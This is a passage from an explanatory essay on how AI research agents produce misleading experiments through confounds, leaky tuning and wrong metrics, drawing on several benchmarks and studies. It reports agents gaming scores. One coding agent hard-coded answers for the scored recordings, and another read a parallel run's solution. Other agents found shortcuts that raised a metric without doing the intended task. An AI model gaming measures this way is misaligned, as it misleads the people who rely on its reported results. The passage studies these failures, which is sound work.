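The agent sees a 3-point lead for the new method. With equal data, though, the old method is 2 points better, whether both get 30,000 messages or both get 50,000. The reported lead is the sum of two effects:

84 − 81 = (84 − 86) + (86 − 81) = −2 + 5

The −2 is the effect of the new method when both methods have 50,000 messages, and the 5 is the effect of the extra data on the old method. The agent's two scores show only the sum of these effects, which is 3. A method effect of 3 and no data effect would have produced the same scores.

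The missing 86% is enough to show that the new method is worse with 50,000 messages, but the fourth condition can matter too. Suppose the missing scores were instead 82% for the old method with 50,000 messages and 78% for the new one with 30,000. The new method would be 2 points better with plenty of data and 3 points worse with little, so a company with few labelled messages should keep the old one. (Each condition also needs several seeds, which multiplies the cost.)

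Rescoring can't fix this comparison. It worked for the duplicated test messages because the saved predictions included answers to 850 clean ones. Here, the new method's saved answers all come from a model trained on 50,000 messages, and the old method's all come from one trained on 30,000. Using another measure or a subset of the test messages would still compare the same two models. The agent could extrapolate from the old method's improvement between 10,000 and 30,000 messages to estimate how it would do with 50,000, but that would be a guess, because nobody has trained that model.

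A reader can often spot a confound like this in a written plan, and some benchmarks include planted confounds for critics to find. But Ding and colleagues conclude from their survey of AI scientist systems that agents rarely check their own experiments for confounds, though they increasingly check whether an experiment finishes and reports a metric. They argue that checking an experimental design adequately requires rerunning the experiment with a single controlled change.

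### Asking agents to rediscover published findings

In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can design such experiments themselves. They gave agents a research question from each of 30 published papers on how language models behave, along with the datasets and limits on what the agents could run. They withheld the original design and conclusion, so the agents had to choose the comparisons.

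One question is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document appears in a long prompt. According to published work, accuracy is highest when the document is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle. The obvious experiment is to move the document and keep everything else the same.

Wang and colleagues tested four agents, mostly in August 2025. Two were versions of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, one running on OpenAI's o4-mini and the other on GPT-5. The others were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent attempted every task three times.

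To score an attempt, a language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and looks for matches. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the published finding, and recall is the share of the published claims that the agent recovered. The final score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If two of an agent's four claims match two of the three published claims, its precision is 50%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 57 out of 100. A high F1 requires both high precision and high recall, so an agent can't get one by listing every possible conclusion.

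Claude Code did best with an average of 46.7, followed by Codex with 41.9 and OpenHands, which averaged 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini. Results also varied a lot between attempts. On a question about whether models can tell they are being tested, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which means that two of its three attempts got perfect scores and the other got zero.

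### Lower scores where the control matters

Wang and colleagues also rated how much each task depends on controlling for confounds. A rating of 1 means a simple comparison is enough, while a 3 means a naive analysis is likely to mislead. The following averages are calculated from their published ratings and scores for every task.

| Agent | Rating 1 (7 tasks) | Rating 2 (16 tasks) | Rating 3 (7 tasks) | Rating 2, matched (7 tasks) | Rating 3, matched (5 tasks) |
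|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63 | 47 | 29 | 57 | 32 |
| Codex | 65 | 41 | 20 | 48 | 26 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 65 | 35 | 18 | 37 | 16 |
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 50 | 26 | 26 | 33 | 21 |

For three of the agents, scores on the tasks rated as needing the most control are less than half those on the tasks rated as needing the least. But this comparison is itself confounded, because tasks that need more control also tend to need more steps and a more complicated analysis, both of which Wang and colleagues rated separately. Those difficulties could explain the drop even if the agents were good at choosing controls.

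The last two columns partly address the problem by including only tasks rated in the middle for both other difficulties. Every agent still shows the drop. Rescoring helps here because the benchmark contains tasks that differ in their need for a control but not in the other two ratings, whereas the urgent-message experiment had no such combination. But seven and five tasks are very few, and they also differ in subject. A cleaner test would give agents the same question twice, once with a description of the necessary control and once without.

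### Race labels added to notes that already mention race

The worst failures came on a medical task, which was to test whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups than for others. Comparing its predictions for real white and Black patients would not answer this, because the patients also differ in age, illness and many other factors.

In the original study, *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (2024), Yang, Liu and colleagues solved this by comparing versions of the same patient. They had a language model delete any mention of race or ethnicity from published descriptions of 200 patients, then made four versions of each description by adding the label white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. GPT-3.5 wrote ten medical reports for each version, with a projected cost and length of stay. If the deletion worked, the four versions differed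 only in the label. The model projected a higher cost for the white version than for the Black one in 59% of comparisons, and a lower cost in 41%.

According to Wang and colleagues, the agents added race labels to the notes without deleting clues to the patient's actual race. A note might describe a patient as African American and, a line later, as white. Suppose GPT-3.5 projects $1,000 more for white patients than for Black ones, but follows the original clue 60% of the time when clue and label conflict. The two versions of a note would then differ by only $400 on average, which a small study could easily miss. Claude Code scored zero on all three attempts, as did OpenHands with GPT-5. Codex averaged 10.5, and OpenHands with o4-mini averaged 34.2.

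Anyone can check an agent's code to see whether it removed racial and ethnic clues from the patient notes. It is less clear that skipping this step caused the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues write that no agent recovered the control in any run, but a report in their appendix describes an agent that removed the clues from the notes of 100 patients, made five versions of each, and found no significant difference in cost or length of stay.

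That agent had the control and still contradicted the published finding. It would score badly because F1 measures agreement with the original paper, not the quality of the design. Its result could also have other explanations. Only 182 of its 500 requests produced a usable answer, and about 80% of its comparisons were exact ties. It had asked GPT-3.5 for the cost and length of stay in a fixed format, whereas Yang and colleagues asked for a complete report because they had found that asking directly for medical predictions triggered the model's safeguards. To find out which difference mattered, researchers would have to run the agent's experiment with the original request and the original experiment with the agent's request.

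The published finding is also uncertain. The figures Yang and colleagues report appear to be percentages of the 200 patients. If so, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 59% to 41% about one time in 75. That is reasonable evidence of bias, but a benchmark that treats the finding as certain will sometimes mark a correct experiment wrong. Wang and colleagues classified only 5% to 11% of the agents' unmatched claims as plausible alternatives, which suggests that such errors are rare, although they knew the published answer when they made that judgement.

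### A second attempt that may only have fixed the format

Another report in the appendix contains a less obvious confound. The agent tested whether language models get better answers when they review and correct their own work. GPT-4o's accuracy on 30 school mathematics problems rose from 63% to 93% after one round of self-correction and to 97% after two. The agent concluded that self-correction strongly improves stronger models' performance in mathematics, which contradicts the title of the original paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

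The 63% looks suspicious because the older and weaker GPT-3.5 got 83% on its first try. GPT-4o may have solved many of the problems the first time but not written the answers in the form the scoring program expected, and the later rounds may have fixed the form. With only 30 problems, the low score could also be due to chance. Reading the saved first answers would show whether format was the cause, so checking for this confound might not require a new run.

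Even if the first answers were wrong, the experiment would still need a control. Self-correction gives the model both an instruction to look for mistakes and another attempt at the problem. A control condition could give it another attempt without the instruction. The result would be evidence that the model can find its own errors only if self-correction improved its answers more than the control did.

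### Two unpublished questions

A benchmark of published findings can check an agent's conclusion automatically, but it is poorly suited to crediting a sound experiment that reaches a different result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* instead has experts judge the work itself. The team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan from the civil war study, calls its method a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors review the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to a major conference.

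The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credit for model calls, separate credit for renting GPUs, and full web access. The original authors helped set the budgets, which they thought would be enough for a substantive answer.

In one experiment, an agent investigated whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent trained models to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical. It treated the change in weights from each training run as a direction and studied how the directions relate to one another.

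The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN can become inaccurate without warning when new data no longer resemble the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

Both agents did the engineering without help, except with a bug in the surrounding software. They rented processors, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors rejected both papers, giving 2 out of 6 to the one on personality and 1 out of 6 to the one on TabPFN.

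### What the original authors objected to

The personality paper lacked the kind of control that a two-by-two design supplies. The agent claimed that its trait directions were identifiable because they stood out from random directions. But training a model on any text may change its weights in a characteristic way. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, wanted a comparison with a model trained on general instructions. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the pattern comes from the traits and how much from training itself.

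He also thought the measure might be circular. The agent trained a model on, for example, cheerful text and then counted how many words in the model's output were on a list of cheerful words. A model could score well by picking up the vocabulary without otherwise becoming more cheerful. The agent used only a few training texts, which it had written itself or had a model generate. It had also apparently picked its five main traits by hand, and the results did not hold up when it expanded the set to ten.

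In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this proof by example. Most of the experiments also used artificial changes to the data. On those changes, the paper's own alarm, which used only the model's predictions, beat two published methods. On data that had really shifted, the alarm's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and the agent did not run the published methods there. The agent also wrote its own version of one of them, D3M, although the original code was public, so that baseline might have been weak.

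These faults would take very different amounts of work to investigate. The last column of the table shows whether each one would need rescoring, a corrected rerun or a redesigned experiment.

| Original authors' objection | What an AI review had already pointed out | How to find out whether it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The word lists may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity | Rescore the saved texts with independent judges |
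| The agent wrote its own version of D3M | The paper relies on reimplementations and not on released code | Corrected rerun with the public code |
| The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case | Redesign with traits from an established list |
| A few failed signals don't prove that none works | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage | Find a signal that works, or give a theoretical argument that none can |

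### Caveats in place of new experiments

The AI reviews came before the human ones, while the agents could still change their experiments. Each agent could call on an AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF and a conference review form, and the agent could also send drafts to three outside reviewing tools. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance.

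According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents mostly responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, even though they had money and time left to do something better. The personality agent used just over a third of its $3,000, and the TabPFN agent about 40%. The TabPFN agent had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, though the original deadline was more than 100 hours away. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

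They did run some new experiments. After one rejection, the personality agent ran several stronger tests that the reviewer had demanded. It later ran the right control, comparing its method with a rival method on an equal training budget, and reported the result, which overturned the paper's main claim. But neither agent went back and chose better data or started again with a different approach.

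A caveat can be the right correction. If a paper claims that no internal signal can work but has evidence on only six, the honest fix is to claim only that those six failed. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, such signals don't work, so the narrower claim is probably true. He also praised the paper's thorough account of its limitations, but still gave it the lowest possible score. The agent's task was to build an alarm, and an accurate list of the evidence's weaknesses doesn't help anyone build one.

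Adding a caveat about a confound helps even less. The personality agent could have correctly written that some of the structure in its directions might come from training in general, but readers still wouldn't know how much. One more training run, on general instructions, would start to answer that, whether or not the result supported the agent's claim.

This gives some reason to doubt that AI critics will make AI research easier to judge. In these two projects, AI critics found many of the faults that experts later considered most serious. Part of the problem was that the reviews mixed these faults with many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

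A critic could help by saying which new result would change its verdict, as the two human reviewers did. Africa said that running the experiments he suggested could raise his score. Nguyen asked for more datasets with real changes, but said they were mainly for completeness and would not affect his score unless the paper also had a new method. An agent that took every request equally seriously might have spent its remaining budget on those datasets and still had its paper rejected.

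The AI reviewer may also be less discerning than it looks. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as perceptive, as the researchers acknowledge. Testing whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones would require giving it some good papers, preferably on the same questions.

### A second model, and the limits of two papers

To check whether Claude or its surrounding software caused the problems, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with the same budgets. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost 100 hours unused. It improved on the earlier run by finding and using a dataset with a real change. But its experiments were again too small to support much of a conclusion, and it contributed nothing new and ended with another negative result. The researchers do not report a score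 from the original authors for this run.

The repeat makes it harder to attribute the poor designs to unspent money alone, because GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of its budget trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. The aim was to see whether the failures would recur under a different setup, and most did. The software changed along with the model, so the repeat isn't a clean comparison of models.

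It is less clear why the agents didn't redesign their experiments. The researchers disagree, with some blaming a lack of creativity and others a tendency to get stuck on an early idea. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing. A human researcher facing a deadline might also add a paragraph on limitations instead of redesigning the experiment.

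Two papers and five runs, including two early trials, can't show how often AI agents leave out controls. The sample also covers only open-ended questions, which may be harder for agents than the research AI companies most want to automate. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias.

The reviewers weren't blind either. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months working on the same questions, so the low scores could partly reflect a preference for their own approach or a prejudice against AI. This objection applies less to the particular faults they found, because someone else can check whether the agent used a word list or reimplemented D3M. To separate the quality of the papers from the reviewers' knowledge of who wrote them, the study would need four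 conditions, with papers by people and by AI systems, each presented to some reviewers as human work and to others as AI work. The original authors could hardly take part, since they would recognise their own paper.

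## Wrong metrics: results from AI agents that change on fresh data or another measure

An experiment with every control in place can still mislead if its score measures the wrong thing. Suppose a bank tests a fraud detector on 100 transactions, of which 95 are legitimate (negatives) and 5 are fraudulent (positives). A detector that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 95%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of negatives and the share of positives it gets right, is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, and its AUC is 0.5.

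As with the urgent messages, accuracy can rank two programs in the wrong order. A second program that catches four of the five frauds and raises ten false alarms has a lower accuracy, 89%, but a balanced accuracy of about 85%. Rescoring the saved predictions is enough to show this.

Balanced accuracy has a weakness too, because half of this composite score depends on just five transactions. Missing one more fraud would lower the score by 10 points, as much as raising 19 more false alarms. Rescoring each half separately would show that a lead depended on a single transaction, but the bank would need more fraud cases to find out which program catches more fraud.

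Rescoring doesn't help if an agent optimised its program against the same 100 transactions. Suppose the agent saw its score after every change and ended up with five rules, each matching the exact amount and date of one fraud. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC would all be perfect. Only a test on fresh transactions, not used in the search, could show whether the program detects any other fraud.

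### Two coding agents and a score they could see

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build part of an app that checks how well people have memorised the Quran. Given a speech-recognition transcript, the program must identify the verses recited and split the transcript by verse, or abstain if the recording isn't a recitation. The data were 258 recordings from real users, four of which were not recitations.

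The agents worked in a loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised under the name autoresearch. An agent edits a program, scores it, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this without supervision. The agents designed the algorithm, but people chose the data and this measure:

research score = detection error + split error + abstention error

Detection error reflects how often the program names the wrong verses, and split error is the share of words it assigns to the wrong verse. Abstention error is the share of non-recitations it fails to reject. Lower scores are better, and a program that always abstains scores 2.0.

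In the first study, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. Claude Code's final scores ranged from 0.062 to 0.088, and Codex's from 0.005 to 0.010. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe Claude Code's lead as 6 to 10 times in one place and more than 10 times in another. The averages, 0.078 and 0.007, differ by a factor of 11.

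Two Codex programs scored 0.0050 and 0.0061, where lower is better. These scores beat the official answers themselves, which scored about 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels. Much of Codex's advantage came from specific verse numbers written into its code. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 of them, and one program matched a particular garbled transcript directly to its answer. Claude Code's programs contained no such verse numbers. The agents were optimising on the same recordings that determined their scores, and the failure report printed the correct verses whenever a program made a mistake.

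Memorisation didn't account for all of Codex's lead. After 13 experiments, about when Claude Code stopped, Codex's error was already roughly half of Claude Code's. Anyone who read the code could confirm that Codex had memorised answers, but they couldn't tell how good the rest of its algorithm was. The researchers couldn't find out by rescoring the programs on unseen recordings either, because the agents had already worked with all 258.

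### What held-out recordings changed

For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues gave the agents 151 recordings and kept 107 for a final test. Both agents started over, with three new runs each. The researchers removed the correct verses from the failure reports and told both agents in the instructions that there was a hidden test set. They also gave each run its own isolated copy of the files, because a Codex run had read another run's unfinished solution through a shared version history.

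| Run | Score on the agents' recordings | Test score | Test score without abstention | Abstention error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 | 0.5 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0 |

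Codex's average error was 3.4 times lower than Claude Code's on the recordings they had optimised against, but about twice as high on the test recordings (0.251 against 0.121).

That reversal comes entirely from one recording. The test set had only two non-recitations, so the abstention error could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. In its second run, Codex mistook one of the non-recitations for a recitation, which counted against it as much as getting the verses wrong in half of the 105 real recitations. Without the abstention component, Codex has the lower average, 0.085 against 0.121.

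Neither ranking is well supported. Without abstention, Codex wins seven of the nine pairings of a Codex run with a Claude Code run, but if the agents were equally good, Codex would still do at least this well one time in five. The agents' best runs are practically tied, at 0.079 and 0.080. Askarbekuly and colleagues suggest that Claude Code's programs are more robust to rare events, but the evidence from the test is one mistake in twelve decisions. If the agents were equally reliable, either was equally likely to make that mistake.

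The second study showed how well Codex's algorithm worked on new recordings, which the first could not. After seeing the memorised answers in the first study, Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected the algorithm to do badly. But in the second study, Codex memorised no answers, and its algorithm worked at least as well as Claude Code's. The earlier memorisation had inflated Codex's score, but it was not a sign that Codex's algorithm was worse.

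It is less clear what stopped the memorisation. The researchers changed four things at once and acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects, although in the paper's conclusion they credit telling the agents about the test set. To test that explanation, they would have to rerun the experiment and vary only whether the agents were told.

Both agents also found a fault in the measure without running a new experiment. They declined to fit one training recording because they thought its official answer was wrong, and people who checked the answer after the studies agreed.

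### One recording in a tenfold improvement

The abstention component also affects the paper's most practical result. The app's existing program, which people had built and improved over several months, scored 0.760 on the test recordings. The best agent-built program scored 0.079, and Askarbekuly and colleagues describe it as about ten times better.

The published components allow a quick rescoring:

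| | Detection error | Split error | Abstention error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing program | 0.171 | 0.089 | 0.5 | 0.760 |
| Best agent-built program | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.079 |

Nearly two thirds of the old program's error comes from failing to reject one recording. Without that component, the old program's total error is 0.260 and the new program's is 0.079, so the new program is about 3.3 times better. This is still a large improvement and a good reason to replace the old program, as the developers did.

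The developers chose the winning program by its test score, which somewhat inflates that score. The old program's score may also be inflated, because people had tuned it on about 20 of the 258 recordings, and some of those may have been in the test set. A new batch of recordings would avoid both problems, but it would need many more non-recitations to show how well either program rejects them.

### Testing the automated weak-to-strong researcher outside its search

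Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a research problem with a single score to maximise. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

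Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 70% with only the teacher's help, its PGR is 0.5.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They were asked to train a model to judge which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The teacher was a Qwen model with about 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with about 4 billion. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23.

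Those figures aren't a fair comparison of people and agents, because the agents had far more working time, started with the researchers' baseline code and could invent new methods. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* therefore describes the result as an improvement over a "bounded human comparison".

The 0.97 is also, in effect, a validation score, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents never received the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. An agent could therefore train a model with many seeds, keep the version with the best test score and build on it.

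The researchers therefore tried two of the leading methods on mathematics and coding tasks that had not been used in the search. They could adjust the methods' settings but not add or remove components. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which summarises the study, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

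The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method learned more than the quirks of one test set. If the researchers chose its settings by test score, the figure is slightly too high, but that could hardly explain a result so far above zero. The coding result suggests the method's usefulness depends on the task.

Moving to a larger model was less successful. Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about the helpfulness of chatbot replies. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes it as one of the best and gives its original PGR as 0.78. So the method that reached 0.97 may not have been tested at this scale.

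The disappointing result has at least two possible explanations. The method may exploit something specific to the small models and the original dataset, or the researchers may have adapted it badly. The method needs an estimate of how strongly the untrained model prefers one reply to another, and they got this only by asking the model to choose A or B in a single word. They suspect that letting the model reason first might work better, but someone would have to run that version to find out.

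Even fresh questions from the same field can be too similar to the old ones. In mathematics and coding, the agents found shortcuts that raised PGR without using the weak teacher, and these shortcuts also worked on the separate test questions that were supposed to be different. A high PGR reached this way is not evidence of learning from a weak teacher, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

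### Optimising several benchmarks at once

Another response is to make it harder for an agent to raise its score by exploiting one dataset. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems, such as reducing deception or resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each problem, an agent optimised its method on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another hidden.

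The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the separate benchmarks. Each improvement was the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. With three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting one benchmark.

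This protection can also let the weakest benchmark dominate the composite score. If the third share rises from 1% to 5%, the geometric mean goes from 19% to 32%. On a small benchmark, a change of 4 points could easily be noise. Comparisons of two methods should therefore consider the separate shares as well as the combined score.

For all ten problems, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised on only one benchmark, the results did not generalise. Chen and colleagues warn that the winning score is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

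Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for further testing, so it was no longer fresh data for that method. Their final test used separate conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, although these were still far smaller than the models leading companies sell.

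### Book clusters that scored well but were unusable

Fresh data can't correct a measure that leaves out part of the goal. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments that AI agents ran over twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system.

One part sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters for customers to browse. Each book gets a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code belong to the same broad cluster, and books that also share the second code belong to a narrower one. The agent maximised weighted coherence:

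weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity between books in the same cluster at the first three levels. The agent found it could raise the score just by allowing more codes. If a million books share 10 codes at the first level, the average cluster has 100,000 books, but with 10,000 codes it has 100. Smaller clusters tend to contain more similar books, but at the deeper levels many clusters shrank to a single book, which is no use to someone browsing.

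Rescoring is enough to expose this problem, since anyone with the saved codes can count the clusters that contain only one book. To fix it, the researchers limited the hierarchy's levels and added measures of cluster size and of how often books in a cluster belong to the same genre. None of the 15 runs met the targets for coherence, genre and cluster size together. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between these targets comes from the problem itself, not from tuning. More than 150 failed experiments support that conclusion, but they can't rule out a design that the agent never tried. The researchers eventually added a separate step after training to process the clusters.

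The problem also makes the headline result harder to interpret. The agent more than doubled coherence, from 0.348 to 0.735, but one of its early improvements was to increase the number of codes, so some of the gain may come from smaller clusters. Comparing the old and new systems at the same cluster size would show how much of it does.

### A shop's recommendations and what its customers buy

The other system recommends books similar to one a customer has bought. Its measure, Recall@6, is how often the customer's next purchase is among the six most similar books. The agents reached 6.90%, which is 1.82 times the 3.79% that engineers had reached after four weeks of work.

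That 6.90% was the best result from the 11 dates on which the researchers tested the final model. The average was 6.18%, which reduces the improvement to 1.63 times. The agents still clearly improved recall when all 11 dates are counted, but the average is a better estimate of how much.

This system's only metric didn't measure how many books it covered, although Chandran and colleagues argue that having just one metric meant the system could not fixate on a metric. The engineers' version covered only about 17% of the books, those with a record of customers buying them alongside others. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and added a way to place the remaining books using their text. Coverage grew 5.8 times, but recall didn't improve. The agent could spot the problem because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data, and it made the change even though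 its score didn't reward coverage.

Neither recall nor coherence directly measures whether customers are better off. Chandran and colleagues say both have tracked customer behaviour in the past, but they have not yet confirmed that these gains do, and they have begun trials with customers. Past purchases can't replace those trials, because they don't show what customers would have bought if the shop had given them different recommendations.

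## Judging an experiment from its written plan alone

The checks described so far used something an experiment had left behind, such as code, saved predictions or a suspicious score. A critic who reads a plan before anyone runs it has only the text. That may not be enough, because Luo and colleagues found that an AI auditor reading finished papers did little better than guessing until it also had the logs and code. But design flaws are easiest to fix in the plan, so it would help to know how many a reader can catch there.

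### Planting one flaw in a published experiment

To test a critic, researchers need plans with known faults. Two independently written plans differ in so many ways that experts may disagree about which is better. Ebadian and colleagues avoided this by pairing each plan with a copy that contains one extra flaw. Their benchmark has 1,858 pairs, drawn from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences selected for talks or special mention.

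To build a pair, a language model lists the facts of one experiment in a paper, including its data, tuning, measures and controls, and marks anything the paper leaves out as unspecified. The model then turns this list into a plan. Claude Opus 4.6 chooses a flaw and introduces it with a small edit. In the urgent-message experiment, for example, the original plan might call for trying forty combinations of settings for each method. The tampered plan might tune only the new method, in wording that sounds fair: "To keep the comparison fair, both methods will use the settings that work best for the new method."

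Claude models also run the other checks, which discard a pair if the edit matches another experiment in the paper, if a single experiment could satisfy both plans, if a reader would need the paper to see the flaw, or if the wording reveals which copy was tampered with. The benchmark therefore contains only flaws that these models could think of and recognise.

Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the pairs, or about 380. In another 7.8%, the experiment no longer meets the conditions of a theorem or guarantee it relies on. Some edits remove the situation in which the idea under test could help, for example by testing a method for long documents on short ones. Stronger models generally did better than weaker ones on every kind of flaw.

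Leakage accounts for only about 50 pairs (2.8%). Many real leaks would not appear in a plan. For example, the workshop paper's original plan named suitable datasets, and the code later introduced the overlap between training and test data.

Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that a group of models had judged correctly, to keep the benchmark difficult. This filter lowers the scores, so they don't show what share of ordinary design flaws a model would catch.

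### Why each pair appears twice

A model sees the research question and both plans, and picks the plan it considers sounder. It judges each pair twice, once with the original plan first and once with the tampered plan first. Otherwise, a model could get credit for tending to pick whichever plan comes first.

The main score counts a pair only if the model picks the original both times, so random guessing scores 25% (0.5 × 0.5). A second score counts each judgement separately, so guessing scores 50%. Together, the two scores show how often a model contradicts itself.

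| Judge | Right both times | Right once | Wrong both times | Share of single judgements right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first plan | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 47% | 10% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.9% | 16–20% | 2–6% | 86–88% |

The middle two columns for the Claude models are calculated from the published scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, about the same as Opus 5, but it declined to answer 7.8% of all pairs.

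Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on nearly half the pairs when the two plans were shown in the opposite order. Ebadian and colleagues had another model check its reasoning in the 871 cases where it was right in only one order. In 801 of them, it had identified the planted flaw and explained why it mattered when it chose correctly. Most models were right more often when the original plan came first, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this.

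So Opus 4.6 could explain far more of the flaws than you would expect from its score of 43%. But anyone relying on it would get a persuasive argument for one plan or the other, depending on the order of the plans, and would have to work out which argument was right.

### Giving credit for admitting a leak

In one published example, a model identified an information leak in the tampered plan's captions but still chose that plan. It described the leak as minor and "explicitly disclosed", and rated this better than the original plan's failure to specify the procedure.

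To see what is wrong with this reasoning, suppose the experiment tests whether a system can learn to recognise objects without labels. In the tampered plan, the training captions name the objects, while the original plan doesn't explain how the captions are written. The system in the tampered plan could succeed by learning from the names, so a high score would not support the claim. Disclosing the leak helps readers discount the result, but the experiment still wouldn't show whether the system can learn without labels. The original might have the same problem, so a careful critic would ask about its captions, but the tampered plan is already known to need a different design.

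The way the pairs are built may encourage this mistake. The original plan omits any detail that the paper omitted, while an edit that introduces a flaw often adds a detail. A judge who prefers specific plans, which is usually sensible, can then end up choosing the flawed one.

Another model preferred a tampered plan to the original on the grounds that the tampered plan followed common practice in its field, while the original was less standard and made the task unnecessarily difficult. Common practice can be a reason to trust a design, but it has also included weak baselines and tuning on test data.

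Ebadian and colleagues gave models extra help on 896 difficult pairs of plans. Accuracy rose when they told a model that one plan contained a flaw, and rose again when they named the kind of flaw. Reviewing the two plans separately and sorting the criticisms by severity also helped. These gains fit with the reversals, because they suggest that models have often learned the relevant principle but don't give it enough weight. In practice, though, nobody knows in advance that a plan contains exactly one flaw, or what kind it is.

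### How reliable the labels are

People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs and judged the flaw real and consequential in 166. The sample deliberately included many pairs that the strongest models had missed. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%.

We shouldn't expect any judge to score 100%. An ideal judge that picked the original on every valid pair and on half the others would score about 93%, about 15 points above Opus 5. The pairs that three strong models all missed are the least reliable, since reviewers accepted only 52 of the 79 they checked, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.

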